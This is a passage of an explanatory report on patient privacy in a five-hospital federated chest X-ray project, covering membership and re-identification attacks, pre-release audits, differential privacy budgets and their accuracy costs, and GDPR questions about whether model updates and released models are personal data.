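An insider can follow how the model's error on one patient's X-ray changes from round to round. *United We Defend* (Bai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that using several rounds "significantly boosts" membership attacks, and that protecting only the final model is not enough. In its experiments without medical data, the difference between training records and other records widened clearly after 60 rounds.

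A hypothetical calculation shows roughly how much an attacker could gain from seeing several versions of a model. Suppose a patient's average score differs by half a standard deviation between models that trained on the record and models that did not. An attack using one version would then have an AUC of 0.64, and an attack using ten versions with unrelated random variation would have an AUC of 0.87. Successive rounds produce very similar models, so the real gain from ten versions would be smaller, but an insider has a hundred versions to use.

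The hospitals can reduce this risk by training for fewer rounds and agreeing to delete old versions of the model. They should also all use the same protection, because Bai and colleagues found that if only some participants defend themselves, those participants' training records can become easier to distinguish from those of the undefended participants.

### From a recovered record to a named person

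Membership inference usually starts with a named person whose record the attacker already has. Attacks that recover a record, such as gradient inversion, start without a name, so the attacker then has to link the recovered X-ray or note to a person (re-identification).

Matching chest X-rays from the same patient is easier than it might seem. Packhäuser and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Learning-based Patient Re-identification Is able to Exploit the Biometric Nature*, trained a model to decide whether two X-rays showed the same person. It reached an AUC of 0.994 and was right for 95.55% of pairs. *X-ray Recognition* (2023) also reports accurate matching on public datasets.

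Matching a pair is easier than finding one person in a large archive. If the model wrongly matched 4.45% of pairs from different people, a search through 100,000 patients would return about 4,450 false matches as well as the right one. A stricter cut-off would reduce that number, as would knowing more about the patient. If the attacker used the patient's age, sex and hospital to narrow the search to 200 candidates, it would return about nine false matches.

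The attacker also needs named X-rays to compare with the recovered image. The *Report of the Medical Image De-Identification (MIDI) Task Group* (2023) treats this as an ordinary problem of linking records, where the risk depends on how likely an intruder is to have a nearly complete register of comparable images. A stranger is unlikely to have one, but a hospital employee or a hacker who has stolen an X-ray archive might. The most realistic danger for the five hospitals is therefore that someone who already has access to one of their archives obtains a recovered image.

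The link does harm only if the attacker learns something new from it. The attacker learns little by matching a recovered X-ray to the same X-ray in hospital B's archive, but learns more if the recovered record also includes a diagnosis or if the match connects a patient's records at two hospitals. An attacker may not need to match recovered notes if staff left a name in the text.

### Facts about a whole hospital

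A model can also reveal something about a hospital without exposing any particular patient. An attacker might want to know what share of hospital A's patients caught an infection on the ward, or whether its staff label X-rays carelessly. The method is similar to membership inference. The attacker trains some reference models on data in which 10% of A's patients have the infection and others on data in which 30% do, then checks which group the hospitals' model resembles more closely.

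The finished model combines what it learned from all five hospitals, so it reveals little about any one of them. Hospital A is the easiest target because it supplies 40% of the patients. The coordinator would have a much better chance of learning about A's patients if it could see A's own updates, which can reveal the share of patients with each diagnosis. Secure aggregation hides those updates, but it doesn't hide what can be inferred from the combined update.

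An attacker may also try to work out which hospital held a particular patient's record. *Membership Inference Attacks on Machine Learning* (2021), a survey, covers this attack, known as source inference. In a federation across five countries, a correct answer would link the patient to one hospital in one country. The medical audits described here measured risks to patients, so there is much less evidence on how well attacks that identify hospitals work.

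### The audit before release

The hospitals should first decide what they will release and to whom. An online service that returns a probability gives an attacker less information than the model's weights do. But limiting how many queries each user can make will not prevent membership inference, because the attacker may need to submit the patient's X-ray only once.

A quick first check is the ratio between the model's average error on training patients and its average error on test patients. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) found that this ratio was strongly related to the success of the likelihood-ratio attack. Each hospital can calculate it without sending out any records. If the errors are 0.20 in training and 0.50 in testing, the model is probably memorising. A ratio close to 1 suggests that most patients are at low risk, but a few may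 still be very exposed.

The full audit follows the 200-model method. Training a complete federated model 200 times would take about three months if each run took 11 hours, as the UK–Thailand test did. If the hospitals keep a large model fixed, they can instead train 200 small final layers side by side in one run, much as Askari and Golnari did at a single site. Each update would grow from tens of kilobytes to several megabytes, which is still manageable.

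For each of the 200 layers, every hospital randomly chooses half of its patients and keeps the list private. Afterwards it calculates each patient's attack AUC on its own computers:

attack AUC = Φ((m₁ − m₀) / √(s₁² + s₀²))

Here m₁ and s₁ are the mean and standard deviation of the patient's converted scores from layers trained on that patient's data, m₀ and s₀ are the corresponding values for layers trained without it, and Φ turns the result into a probability using the standard bell curve. For the patient with the unusual pneumonia, this gives Φ(2/√2), or 0.92. The audit layers also leak information about patients, so the hospitals should use secure aggregation for this run and delete the layers afterwards.

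The hospitals then repeat the calculation with randomly shuffled membership lists, because taking the highest score among several X-rays makes patients look slightly exposed even when nothing has leaked. Askari and Golnari found that with random membership, 1% of patients still scored above about 0.61. Real results need to be well above that level.

If the hospitals cannot train 200 versions, they can use the attack that needs only one or two reference models, but they will learn less about individual patients. For a language model, they should follow Ronaghi and colleagues by testing several levels of attacker knowledge, using matched patients from outside the training data and separating standard wording from personal details.

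| What to report | Why |
|---|---|
| Share of patients with an attack AUC of at least 0.9 and at least 0.95 | An average can hide them |
| Share of members caught at 0.1% false alarms | Shows whether an attacker can be confident about anyone |
| The same figures with random membership | Shows how much is chance |
| Results for unusual patients and small groups | They are usually the most exposed |
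| What the attacker knew, including earlier rounds | A user and an insider face different tasks |
| Chance of membership after a positive result, starting from 1%, 10% and 50% | Shows what a result means for different attackers |

The figures in the last row would be 34%, 85% and 98% with a test that identifies 5% of members at a 0.1% false-alarm rate. *Estimating Model-Level Membership Inference Vulnerability Without Reference Models* (2025) says that measuring attacks at a low false-alarm rate also fits the GDPR's test of what is "reasonably likely".

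Hospital E can't measure a 0.1% false-alarm rate on its 60 test patients, because one false alarm would make the rate 1.7%. The hospitals should add up their counts before calculating the rate. As with the test scores, they should combine small groups before publishing anything.

If the audit finds many exposed patients, the easiest changes are shorter training and a simpler final layer, after which the hospitals should repeat the diagnostic tests and the audit. Removing the most exposed patients is less attractive, because the next most unusual patients may then stand out and the model may get worse at rare cases. If a few patients remain highly exposed after the shorter training and simpler final layer, the hospitals need to limit each patient's influence during training. TUM (2026), the Munich university where several of the Nature study's researchers work, reports that they recommend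 assessing each patient's risk before release and strictly controlling access to models. For the five hospitals, that means offering the classifier to named hospitals under contract and keeping the weights private unless the audit finds very few exposed patients.

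## Limiting what any one patient adds to the model

If shorter training and a simpler final layer still leave a few patients highly exposed, the hospitals can use differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can change what they publish. They usually do this by adding random noise during training. The limit holds against every attack, including future ones. But the noise makes the model less accurate, and small hospitals and small groups of patients tend to lose the most accuracy.

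### What differential privacy promises

A survey method from 1965 shows how random answers can protect individuals. A researcher who wants to know how many people have taken an illegal drug asks each respondent to toss a coin in private. Anyone who gets heads answers truthfully. Anyone who gets tails tosses again and says yes for heads and no for tails. Drug users then say yes 75% of the time and everyone else 25%, so a single yes proves little. The researcher can still estimate the total. If 40% of respondents say yes, about 30% have taken the drug.

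Differential privacy extends this to any procedure with randomness in it, including training a model. Gomez, Kulynych and colleagues (2025), in *Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning*, give the standard definition. Take two sets of records, D and D′, that differ only in one patient's data. For every set of possible results S,

P(training on D gives a result in S) ≤ e^ε × P(training on D′ gives a result in S) + δ

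and the same holds with D and D′ swapped.

Epsilon (ε) is the privacy budget, and a smaller ε gives stricter protection. Apart from a small allowance δ, no result is more than e^ε times as likely with the patient's data as without it. That factor is about 2.7 when ε = 1 and 2,981 when ε = 8. In the drug survey it is 75/25 = 3, which makes ε about 1.1, as Cyffers (2025) points out in *Setting ε is not the Issue in Differential Privacy*.

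Delta (δ) is an allowance for rare failures. A hospital group that published the full record of one randomly chosen patient out of 30,000 would satisfy the definition with δ = 1/30,000, so δ has to be well below one divided by the number of patients. Even δ = 0.00001, a common choice, would allow the group to publish a patient's full record 30% of the time. The five hospitals would do better with 0.000001.

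The guarantee covers only what happens because a patient took part. A privately trained model can still learn that smokers often have lung disease, and so reveal something about a smoker whose data it never used. Private training can also help an attacker match X-rays to written reports. Tayebi Arasteh, Lotfinia and colleagues (2026) tested such matching in *Selective Linkage Precision for Released Medical Vision-Language Models*, after narrowing the candidates by sex, age and type of view. Among the 100 most confident matches in one American collection, a public model got 22% right. It got 47% right after private training of its final layers, and 63% after ordinary training. This didn't break the guarantee, because the matched X-rays were not in the private training data.

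### Clipping, noise and counting

The usual method is differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD). Each training step works like this:

1. The hospital draws a random batch in which every patient has the same chance of inclusion.
2. It calculates a separate gradient for each patient.
3. It shrinks any gradient longer than a fixed limit, which engineers call clipping. With a limit of 1, the gradient (3, 4), which has length 5, becomes (0.6, 0.8).
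4. It adds up the clipped gradients, adds random noise to the total for each weight, and divides by the batch size. The noise has a standard deviation equal to the clipping limit times a number called the noise multiplier.
5. It updates the weights, and software called a privacy accountant adds the step to the budget spent so far.

Clipping limits each patient's influence, and the noise hides what remains. The privacy accountant calculates the privacy loss from the noise multiplier, the number of training steps and the share of patients in each batch. Some common model designs don't work with this method. Batch normalisation, for example, combines data from the patients in a batch, so the hospital can't calculate each patient's gradient separately. Developers often replace it with group normalisation, according to *Differential Privacy for Deep Learning in Medicine* (Mohammadi, Vejdanihemmat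 and colleagues, 2025), a review of 74 studies.

Larger batches reduce the noise in the averaged gradient. With a clipping limit of 1 and a noise multiplier of 1, the noise on each weight is 1/100 = 0.01 for a batch of 100 and 1/1,000 = 0.001 for a batch of 1,000. Hospital A can use a batch of 1,000. Hospital E has only 300 patients, so even a batch of all 300 would leave noise of 0.0033, and every patient would take part in every step.

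The privacy budget is also used up faster when each patient takes part in a larger share of the training steps. If both hospitals use batches of 100, each of E's patients takes part in one step out of three, and each of A's in one out of 120. Privacy loss grows approximately in proportion to that share times the square root of the number of steps. Over 100 rounds, with five passes over the data in each, A takes 60,000 steps and E takes 1,500, so the product is about 2.0 for A and 12.9 for E. At the same noise level, E's patients therefore lose roughly six times as much privacy.

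The number of weights matters too, because every weight gets its own noise. The averaged gradient here has a length of at most 1. With a batch of 100 and a million weights, the noise has a total length of about √1,000,000 × 0.01 = 10, or about ten times the gradient's maximum. With 1,000 weights, the noise has a length of about 0.3. This comparison overstates the problem for large models, since useful gradients often concentrate in a few directions, but it explains why training only a small final part of the model works better with noise.

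### Protecting an image, a patient or a hospital

A privacy budget means little unless the hospitals say whether it protects a single record or a whole patient. Training software usually protects one example, here one X-ray, but a patient may have many X-rays in the data.

If the limit per image is ε = 1 with δ = 0.00001, the general rule for groups gives a patient with six X-rays ε = 6 and δ = 6 × e⁵ × 0.00001, or about 0.009. That makes the chance of failure almost 900 times higher. In the study of X-rays and reports, Tayebi Arasteh, Lotfinia and colleagues calculated that a budget of 1.99 per image became 246.96 for a patient with 124 images, with δ around 10¹⁰³. Because δ works like a probability, a value above 1 gives no privacy guarantee.

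The simplest remedy is to use one X-ray per patient, which makes protection per X-ray the same as protection per patient. If that discards too much data, the hospitals can cap the number of X-rays per patient or clip all of a patient's gradients together. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025) says protection per person is often the "most straightforward and semantically meaningful" choice. It also describes newer accounting that gives better results than the group rule when each person contributes only a few examples.

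Protection per hospital would hide whether hospital A took part. Researchers developed this kind of limit for networks of phones, where each participant is one person. With 10,000 phones, one clipped update moves the average by at most 0.0001, so a little noise hides it. With five hospitals, one update can move the average by up to 0.2. At a noise multiplier of 1, the noise on every weight would also be 0.2, 20 times as much as with a batch of 100 patients.

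Sampling hospitals at random would not help much either, because all five normally take part in every round. *Mitigating Privacy-Utility Trade-off in Decentralized Federated Learning via f-Differential Privacy* (2025) explains that sampling does improve protection per record, because each step uses only some of the records. Other health projects have the same problem, since they typically have "a few clients with medium to large datasets" (*PLayer-FL*, 2025). The hospitals' participation is also hardly a secret, unlike that of their patients.

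### How much a budget limits an attacker

The definition can be turned into a cap on membership inference. If an attacker accepts a given rate of false alarms,

share of members caught ≤ e^ε × false-alarm rate + δ

With ε = 1, δ = 0.00001 and a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the cap on an attack's true-positive rate is 2.718 × 0.001 + 0.00001, or about 0.27%. With ε = 8, the same formula gives 298%, which is above 100% and so sets no limit. A second inequality, from swapping D and D′, lowers the cap to 99.97%, which still allows an attack to detect almost everyone.

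However, a single pair of ε and δ understates the protection. Gomez and colleagues show that working out whether someone was in the training data of a privately trained model is usually almost exactly as hard as telling which of two bell curves a number was drawn from, when their centres are μ standard deviations apart. Their conversion gives μ = 1.67 for ε = 8 and δ = 0.00001. An attacker who wrongly flags 0.1% of non-members can then correctly identify at most Φ(1.67 − 3.09), or 7.8%, of members. The last column below applies these tighter limits to someone who had a 1% chance of being in the training data before the attack.

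| Epsilon | Cap from ε and δ alone | Cap from fuller accounting | Highest chance of membership after a positive result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27% | 0.24% | 2.4% |
| 2 | 0.74% | 0.48% | 4.6% |
| 4 | 5.5% | 1.5% | 13% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 7.8% | 44% |

The figures in the third column hold only if the hospitals have done the fuller accounting for their own training run.

Researchers disagree about whether large privacy budgets give any useful protection. Ziller and colleagues argued in 2024 that very large budgets can still stop attackers from reconstructing medical images, with little loss of accuracy. They reason that there are so many possible images that an attacker starts with almost no chance of guessing the right one. The attacker can then become thousands of times more likely to succeed and still nearly always fail. Cyffers makes a similar point with a survey of people's favourite emoji.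 With ε = 8, the survey would return a person's true answer 44% of the time if they chose among 3,790 emoji, but 99.97% of the time if the question were yes/no.

Others argue that the formal promise becomes nearly meaningless. *A Critical Review on the Use (and Misuse) of Differential Privacy* (2022) uses the yes/no case to argue that ε = 8 amounts to no protection. In *Evaluating Differentially Private Machine Learning in Practice*, Jayaraman and Evans (2019) found that settings with little loss of accuracy gave meaningless guarantees, while settings with strong guarantees produced useless models. They also found that attacks extracted far less information than the guarantees allowed, which gives some support to the first camp.

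How much a privacy budget protects patients depends on what the attacker already knows. The caps in Gomez and colleagues also apply to reconstructing records and guessing a person's attributes, with the attacker's starting chance of success replacing the false-alarm rate. With ε = 8 and the fuller accounting, a starting chance of one in a million rises to at most 0.1%. For an attacker who has narrowed a record down to 200 candidates, the chance rises from 0.5% to at most 18%, and for one who would guess a diagnosis correctly 25% of the time, it rises to at most 84%. With ε = 1, the last two caps are 1.1% and 34%. A budget of 8 is therefore useful against reconstruction from scratch but weak against someone who wants to know a diagnosis. A budget in the hundreds protects patients only to the extent that known attacks fail.

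### What it costs in accuracy

Kaissis and colleagues combined federated learning with private training on children's chest X-rays in 2021. Mohammadi and colleagues review the main results up to early 2025. In a 2024 study led by Tayebi Arasteh, the AUC on chest X-rays fell from 0.897 to 0.874 at a privacy budget of 7.9 and to 0.840 at 0.5. Performance fell more on other kinds of data, such as photographs of skin, where accuracy dropped from 69% to 43% at a budget of 3.

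Newer work shows the starting model matters more than almost anything else. Tayebi Arasteh, Farajiamiri and colleagues (2026), in *The pretraining domain outweighs the training objective in setting the privacy-utility trade-off*, used 591,884 chest X-rays from five datasets and trained the same network from different starting points. The table gives the average AUC over the five datasets, and the last column is for the age or sex group with the lowest score.

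| Starting model | No noise | ε up to 9 | ε up to 1 | Worst group, ε up to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on other chest X-rays | 0.871 | 0.830 | 0.821 | 0.782 |
| The same, trained privately | 0.844 | 0.779 | 0.772 | 0.697 |
| Trained on web images without labels | 0.857 | 0.754 | 0.732 | 0.663 |
| Trained on labelled everyday photographs | 0.846 | 0.726 | 0.668 | 0.613 |
| Random weights | 0.639 | 0.529 | 0.521 | 0.498 |

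With a good starting model, most of the drop in performance comes from training privately at all. Tightening the privacy budget from 9 to 1 lowers performance by only about one more point. *Differential privacy representation geometry for medical image analysis* (2026) reports a similar pattern, with its best model falling from 0.900 to 0.858 at a budget of 8.2 and to 0.839 at 0.7. So a hospital that accepts a loose budget to preserve accuracy may gain very little. Clipping is probably part of the reason, since it distorts the gradients whatever the budget.

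AUC also understates the loss in performance. At the strictest privacy budget, the share of findings the classifier detected fell from 81% to 78% when training started from a chest X-ray model, and from 79% to 67% when it started from a model trained on everyday photographs.

Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues recovered about half of the performance lost to noise on two datasets by training only small add-on matrices and the final layer of the network, a method called LoRA. On a dataset with 12,000 training X-rays, as many as hospital A has patients, the model scored 0.925 at the strictest privacy budget, compared with 0.943 without noise. However, the smallest dataset in the study was forty times the size of hospital E's, and the training was central rather than federated. Mohammadi and colleagues complain that federated studies often leave out key privacy settings and seldom compare several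 budgets. In one federated MRI study they list, accuracy was 90% both without noise and at a budget of 10, but 82% at a budget of 1.

The best starting model was trained on other hospitals' patients, whom the new privacy budget doesn't cover. Training that model privately as well lowers performance by about five points, as the table shows. Cyffers criticizes the whole practice of starting from "public" data. If those data contain copies of the private data, the stated budget is wrong. The five hospitals should check whether any of their X-rays are in the collection used to train the starting model.

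For all four pretrained starting points, the average score was lowest among patients aged 70 and over. Clipping and noise most weaken what a model can learn from small groups, because few other patients reinforce the same signal. A narrow gap between groups can mean that a model performs poorly for everyone. At the strictest privacy budget, the models that started from random weights had the smallest age gap because they were close to guessing for all patients.

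The classifier may also work less well for patients with rare diseases, because private training limits how much the model can learn from any one unusual record.

### Defences aimed at known attacks

Some researchers try to avoid these drawbacks by altering only the information that gradient inversion uses. In *Shadow defense against gradient inversion attack in federated learning*, Jiang, Ma and Yang (2025) have each hospital run an image generator that imitates an attacker by trying to recreate the training images. The results show which parts of an image are easiest to recover. The software adds noise to those parts before training, but adds less in areas the classifier needs.

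On chest X-rays, the defence lowered the similarity between the attacker's reconstructions and the originals by 0.2 on the SSIM scale. The F1 score, which combines sensitivity with the share of alarms that are correct, was less than 1% below that of the best competing defences. But an image with a lower SSIM score may still be recognisable, and weakening the noise where the diagnosis is visible may expose the diagnosis.

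*A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning* proposes a different method, NODE, which adds noise only at right angles to the gradient. If the gradient is (3, 4), the noise might be (−8, 6), and the hospital sends (−5, 10). The noise doesn't change the component along the true gradient, so for small steps the model improves as fast as before. NODE's noise also shrinks with the gradient near the end of training, whereas ordinary private noise stays the same size. The experiments included chest X-rays and five known attacks.

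NODE keeps the model accurate by fixing the angle between the true gradient and the one the hospital sends, but that fixed angle could also help an attacker. Someone who already has a patient's X-ray could calculate its gradient and check whether the angle fits, at least when the update comes from a single patient. The paper's safety analysis concerns how far a reconstructed image is from the original, which doesn't settle whether this membership test would work.

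*A Novel Federated Learning Framework for Defending Against Gradient Inversion Attacks* (Guo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents HyperFL++, in which each hospital has a second network that generates most of the classifier's weights from a private list of numbers. The hospital shares only the second network's weights and keeps the private numbers and the final layers local. Guo and colleagues report accuracy close to that of ordinary federated averaging. As with FedPer, an outside hospital F would lack the parts that stay local. The shared weights are still learned from patient data, and the method does not limit how much a new attack could extract from them.

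These defences can be worthwhile as an extra layer, especially against a curious coordinator, but the hospitals should not treat them as substitutes for a differential privacy budget. The guarantee of differential privacy holds however a private result is later processed, and the budgets of several releases add up to a total that anyone can calculate. Defences tuned to known attacks have neither property and may fail against a new attack.

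### Choosing the unit, the budget and the place of the noise

The hospitals should first decide whether ε applies to each image or each patient, because an ε that strictly protects one image can give no meaningful protection to a patient with many. They should apply it to each patient and use one X-ray per patient unless the model clearly needs more.

Cyffers argues that a privacy budget is hard to choose because privacy risks are hard to judge, and that this is no reason to prefer methods without a budget. A practical approach is to decide which attacks would do harm, look up the caps for those attacks, and try the strictest acceptable budget first. For the chest X-ray classifier, that means testing ε = 1 before 8. The budget has to cover every training run on the same records, including runs to choose settings. Picking the best round afterwards doesn't reduce the total, because the choice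 depended on the whole run.

The last choice is where to add the noise, which determines how much accuracy the model loses at the chosen budget. If each hospital adds noise during its own training, the protection covers the coordinator, the other hospitals and later users, but hospital E loses a lot of accuracy. If the coordinator adds noise to the combined gradient, it can add much less, but the hospitals must trust it with their exact gradients. With secure aggregation, each hospital can add less than half of the full noise, because five equal portions combine to √5 times one portion.

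The second and third options help hospital E only if the hospitals combine their gradients after every step. Suppose each hospital draws one patient in 30 at random for each step. The batch then averages 1,000 patients, 400 from A and 10 from E, and the noise on the averaged gradient is 0.001 for everyone. Five passes through the data take 150 rounds, which is manageable if the hospitals train only a small part of the model. This arrangement is probably the best for this group, but the hospitals then have to repeat both the accuracy tests and the membership audit.

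| Sign of a bad choice | Likely cause | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| A budget without a unit or δ | Incomplete accounting | Recalculate it per patient |
| The audit catches more members than the cap allows | Faulty clipping, noise or accounting | Do not release the model, and repair the software |
| ε = 1 and ε = 8 score about the same | Budget looser than necessary | Use ε = 1 |
| The average holds up but one group falls sharply | Too little signal from that group | Start from a better model or train fewer weights |
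| A hospital's own model beats the shared one | Too much noise for the amount of data | Use larger joint batches, or stop |

Comparing privacy budgets across projects requires looking at both ε and δ. Gomez and colleagues show that ε = 8 with δ = 10⁻⁹ can be stricter than ε = 6 with δ = 10⁻⁵.

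## Deciding whether updates and models are personal data, and who is responsible

Noise, masks and a careful choice of model reduce what anyone can learn about a patient, but the hospitals still have to decide whether the GDPR covers the updates they send and the model they release. If an update is personal data, the coordinator has security duties and usually needs a contract, patients have rights over the data, and the transfer rules apply if the server is outside the EEA. Most of these requirements do not apply if the update is anonymous.

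### When a model counts as anonymous

In September 2024 the Irish data protection authority asked the EDPB whether a model trained on personal data always counts as anonymous. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) concludes that it does not always, because training can leave information about people "absorbed" in the weights, even if the developers never meant the model to reproduce anyone's data.

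A model is anonymous only if there is an insignificant chance that someone could extract a person's data from it directly, or obtain that data by querying it, whether on purpose or by accident. This must hold for every person in the training data, taking into account all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. Authorities may expect less testing of a model that only a hospital's staff can use than of one on a public website, where anyone can try to attack it.

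No single technique settles whether a model is personal data. Authorities look at how the developers selected and reduced the data, whether they guarded against memorisation, whether they used methods such as differential privacy, and how the model held up against attacks. Passing a test is evidence of resistance only to the attacks tested. The EDPB also suggests documenting the ratio of training data to weights. If the five hospitals trained only a final layer of 1,000 weights, they would have 30 patients per weight. A full classifier with three million weights would have 100 weights per patient, and the hospitals would have to do more to show that it is not personal data.

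The hospitals have to provide evidence that they made the model anonymous. If an authority cannot confirm this from their documents, it can find that they breached the GDPR's accountability principle without first extracting a patient's data from the model.

### Anonymous for whom

In *EDPS v SRB*, the Banco Popular case, the Court of Justice accepted that coded data can be personal for the organisation that coded them and anonymous for somebody else. According to the Court's press release, *The Court of Justice clarifies the scope of the concept* (2025), the Court also found that the shareholders' comments related to the people who wrote them simply because they expressed personal opinions. That reasoning does not apply to updates, which are not opinions, so the hospitals have to examine whether an update relates to any patient. According to the notice in the EU's Official Journal, *Case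 C-413/23 P* (2025), the Court sent the case back to the lower court, so the ruling did not end the dispute.

The judgment also limits how far a recipient can rely on being unable to identify people itself. According to a passage quoted in PPC Land's *Court clarifies personal data definition in pseudonymized transfers*, a person counts as identifiable if the sender of coded data cannot rule out that third parties receiving the data could identify that person. The EDPB concludes in its draft Guidelines on anonymisation that the data are then personal for the new recipient and, indirectly, for the sender. A university that could not identify any of hospital E's patients would therefore hold personal data if it was likely to forward E's updates to a company with a large X-ray archive.

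### The three criteria

The EDPB took comments on the draft until 30 October 2026, so the final text may differ. It sets out three criteria for testing whether data are anonymous:

| Criterion | What it requires |
|---|---|
| No Record Isolation | The data contain no combination of values that belongs to only one person |
| No Linkage | Nobody can match a record in the data to information about the same person elsewhere |
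| No Inference | Nobody can draw a conclusion from the data that is specific and meaningful |

A conclusion is specific if it concerns one identifiable person. It is meaningful if it could affect that person's rights and interests and depends on the data being tested, not on general knowledge.

Data that meet all three criteria are anonymous, while data that fail one need further analysis and may still be anonymous. In one of the EDPB's examples, somebody can match a table of diagnoses to another dataset by sex, year of birth and shortened postcode, so the table fails the No Linkage criterion. But several people share each combination, so the match identifies nobody. The table becomes personal data if the second dataset adds a detail that narrows the match to one person.

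The hospitals can apply the criteria in two ways. The simplified approach ignores differences between parties and treats any information that could help an attacker as available to everyone, so it may treat anonymous data as personal. The contextual approach looks at what each party could realistically do, but it may miss something that a party knows. The hospitals could start with the simplified approach and switch to the contextual one only for the attacks that succeed.

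To check whether a conclusion depends on a person's record, the EDPB suggests comparing two versions of the data, one produced with that record and one without it. Suppose a model gives a patient a 90% probability of pneumonia, and a model trained without that patient's X-rays gives 88%. The 90% prediction then comes almost entirely from what the model learned about other people. If the second model gave 30%, the 90% prediction would come largely from the patient's own record.

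Differential privacy is based on the same comparison. The EDPB's version gives a yes or no for one conclusion about one person, whereas a privacy budget limits the difference for every conclusion about every person. The budget never reduces that difference to zero, so the hospitals would have to argue that what remains is insignificant. The caps on membership attacks given earlier are a reasonable basis for this argument at ε = 1, but it would be hard to defend at ε = 8.

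### One hospital's update

Hospital E should treat its own update as personal data, because it holds the 300 records used to compute the update and can repeat the training without any one of them to see how the update changes.

Whether the coordinator holds personal data depends on its role. Under the EDPB's draft, a university that runs the server on the hospitals' instructions would hold personal data even if it could never identify a patient itself, because identifiability is assessed from the hospitals' perspective.

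A coordinator that decides for itself why and how to use the updates is judged by its own abilities, including attacks it could easily hire someone to run, such as gradient inversion. The EDPB also warns against relying on a party's lack of motivation to attack. It considers most known attacks affordable and expects AI agents to make them cheaper.

In one of the tests described earlier, an attack recovered about 36 images from a batch of 300. If the same were possible with hospital E's update, the update would not be anonymous, even if the other 264 patients could not be identified. The chance of identification must be insignificant for each individual, though protection need not be equally strong for everyone. Data that are anonymous for some people and personal for others count as personal unless the two parts can be separated, which is impossible with an update.

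A recovered X-ray without a name fails No Record Isolation, but somebody still has to connect it to a person. How easy that is depends partly on how well the hospitals protect their archives. In another of the EDPB's examples, a media company shares data that can be linked to individuals only with its own files. Its security is out of date and hackers have broken into its systems before, so the shared data are not anonymous for an outsider who could steal both the data and the files. Similarly, an update that leaks unnamed X-rays is more likely to be personal data if hospital B's archive is easy to break into.

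Masks hide an update from the coordinator but do not always make it anonymous. The EDPB treats encryption as a way of limiting access, because it is designed so that somebody can reverse it, and the same reasoning would apply to masks. The hospitals need to ask whether the coordinator could remove a mask with the help of other participants. If the coordinator works on the hospitals' instructions, whether the update is personal data is judged from their perspective anyway.

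### The combined update

Adding up the updates protects patients better, but hospitals A to D could still together subtract their own contributions from the total to find hospital E's. The EDPB gives a similar example, in which somebody works out one engineer's pay from two salary totals. The four hospitals would learn less, because hospital E's update covers 300 people and they would need a second attack to learn about any one of them.

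The hospitals might forbid this in their agreement, but the EDPB does not treat a contractual ban as a prohibition by law. Contract terms can support technical measures if they are reliable, verifiable and enforceable, but the parties can change or ignore them. A ban in legislation carries more weight because the EDPB generally assumes that people obey the law, unless there is evidence of a real risk that they will not. The Health Data Space Regulation forbids re-identification and allows fines, so from 2029 hospitals working under its permits will have a stronger argument than the five hospitals have now.

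The combined update is the strongest candidate for anonymity in the training process when masks hide each hospital's update and noise protects each patient under a strict privacy budget. Without noise, the hospitals would need good results from leak tests on the combined update and a convincing reason why nobody could isolate one hospital's share.

### The released model

When a classifier diagnoses a new patient at hospital F, the diagnosis is personal data about that patient, but this doesn't make the classifier itself personal data. The EDPB gives a similar example of a bank that learns from old loans which applicants are likely to default, then uses what it learned to assess a new applicant. The conclusion about the new applicant comes from a general pattern, because their record was never in the data.

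For former training patients, however, a model's prediction may count as a meaningful inference, because it can depend on the patient's own record. In earlier tests, including a person's old record sometimes changed the model's later prediction for that person by more than 70 percentage points.

Learning that someone's record is in a dataset can also count as an inference about them. In the EDPB's example, somebody works out that Alex's record was in a dataset about a rowing club, and so learns that Alex is a member of the club. Similarly, if a model was trained only on patients with one disease, working out that someone's record was in the training data reveals that they have the disease.

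An attacker's result only has to be reliable enough to single a person out and treat them differently. In another of the EDPB's examples, an attack correctly works out one employee's salary, but nobody can tell whose it is, so the attack does not break the No Inference criterion. A positive membership test may leave a stranger unsure but make an employer who already suspected the answer almost certain, so the same model could be anonymous for the stranger and personal data for the employer.

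The hospitals therefore have to think about who will have the model. If they publish the weights, they should expect some users to know a lot about particular patients. If they release the model only to named hospitals, fewer people can attack it, but those hospitals have their own patient records and may have treated some of the same people.

Whether a model is personal data can also depend on small design choices. In Askari and Golnari's tests, the share of highly exposed patients ranged from none to more than half, so a claim that one version of the classifier is anonymous would not apply to another.

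The table gives a cautious reading for the five hospitals and assumes that the coordinator works on their instructions. An outside user who cannot obtain an update does not need to assess it.

| | Hospital | Coordinator | Outside user |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hospital's update | Personal | Personal | Does not receive it |
| Combined update, masks only | Treat as personal | Treat as personal | Does not receive it |
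| Combined update, masks and strict noise | Probably anonymous | Probably anonymous | Does not receive it |
| Released model, some patients highly exposed | Personal | Personal | Treat as personal |
| Released model, strict noise and a clean audit | Probably anonymous | Probably anonymous | Probably anonymous |

In *Federated Machine Learning, Privacy-Enhancing Technologies, and Data Protection Laws in Medical Research*, Brauneck, Schmalhorst and colleagues (2023) reviewed 56 publications and concluded that local models are personal data and that the shared model probably is too. They argued that federated learning satisfies the GDPR when hospitals combine it with differential privacy and secure multiparty computation, the family of methods that includes secure aggregation. That conclusion now looks too strong, because the EDPB wants evidence about each model, and differential privacy with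 a loose privacy budget may provide little.

Lieftink and colleagues (2024), in *The potential of federated learning for public health purposes*, interviewed 14 experts and held a panel discussion with five. They found that federated learning helps hospitals use and store less personal data but makes it harder to check the data at the source, and that people had a limited understanding of what could go wrong. The paper came out before Opinion 28/2024 and *EDPS v SRB*, so it could not consider the idea that whether an update counts as personal data may differ between the hospital and the coordinator.

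An anonymous model may not stay anonymous, because attacks improve and more information about people becomes available. The EDPB therefore advises periodic reassessment. If the chance of identification is no longer insignificant, the GDPR applies again and the hospitals are responsible for any further use of the model.

### Who is responsible for what

The five hospitals are joint controllers for the shared training, but each remains the sole controller for its own archive and ordinary care. The EDPB says the parties should work out these roles before they process any data.

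Making the coordinator a processor may help hospital A. German law generally forbids A to give others the records it uses for its own research, and this ban might cover updates that are personal data. The GDPR does not count a processor as a third party, so A has a better case for sending updates to a university that acts on the hospitals' instructions than to one that pursues its own research. A should still ask its data protection authority, because the university would also be working for the other four hospitals.

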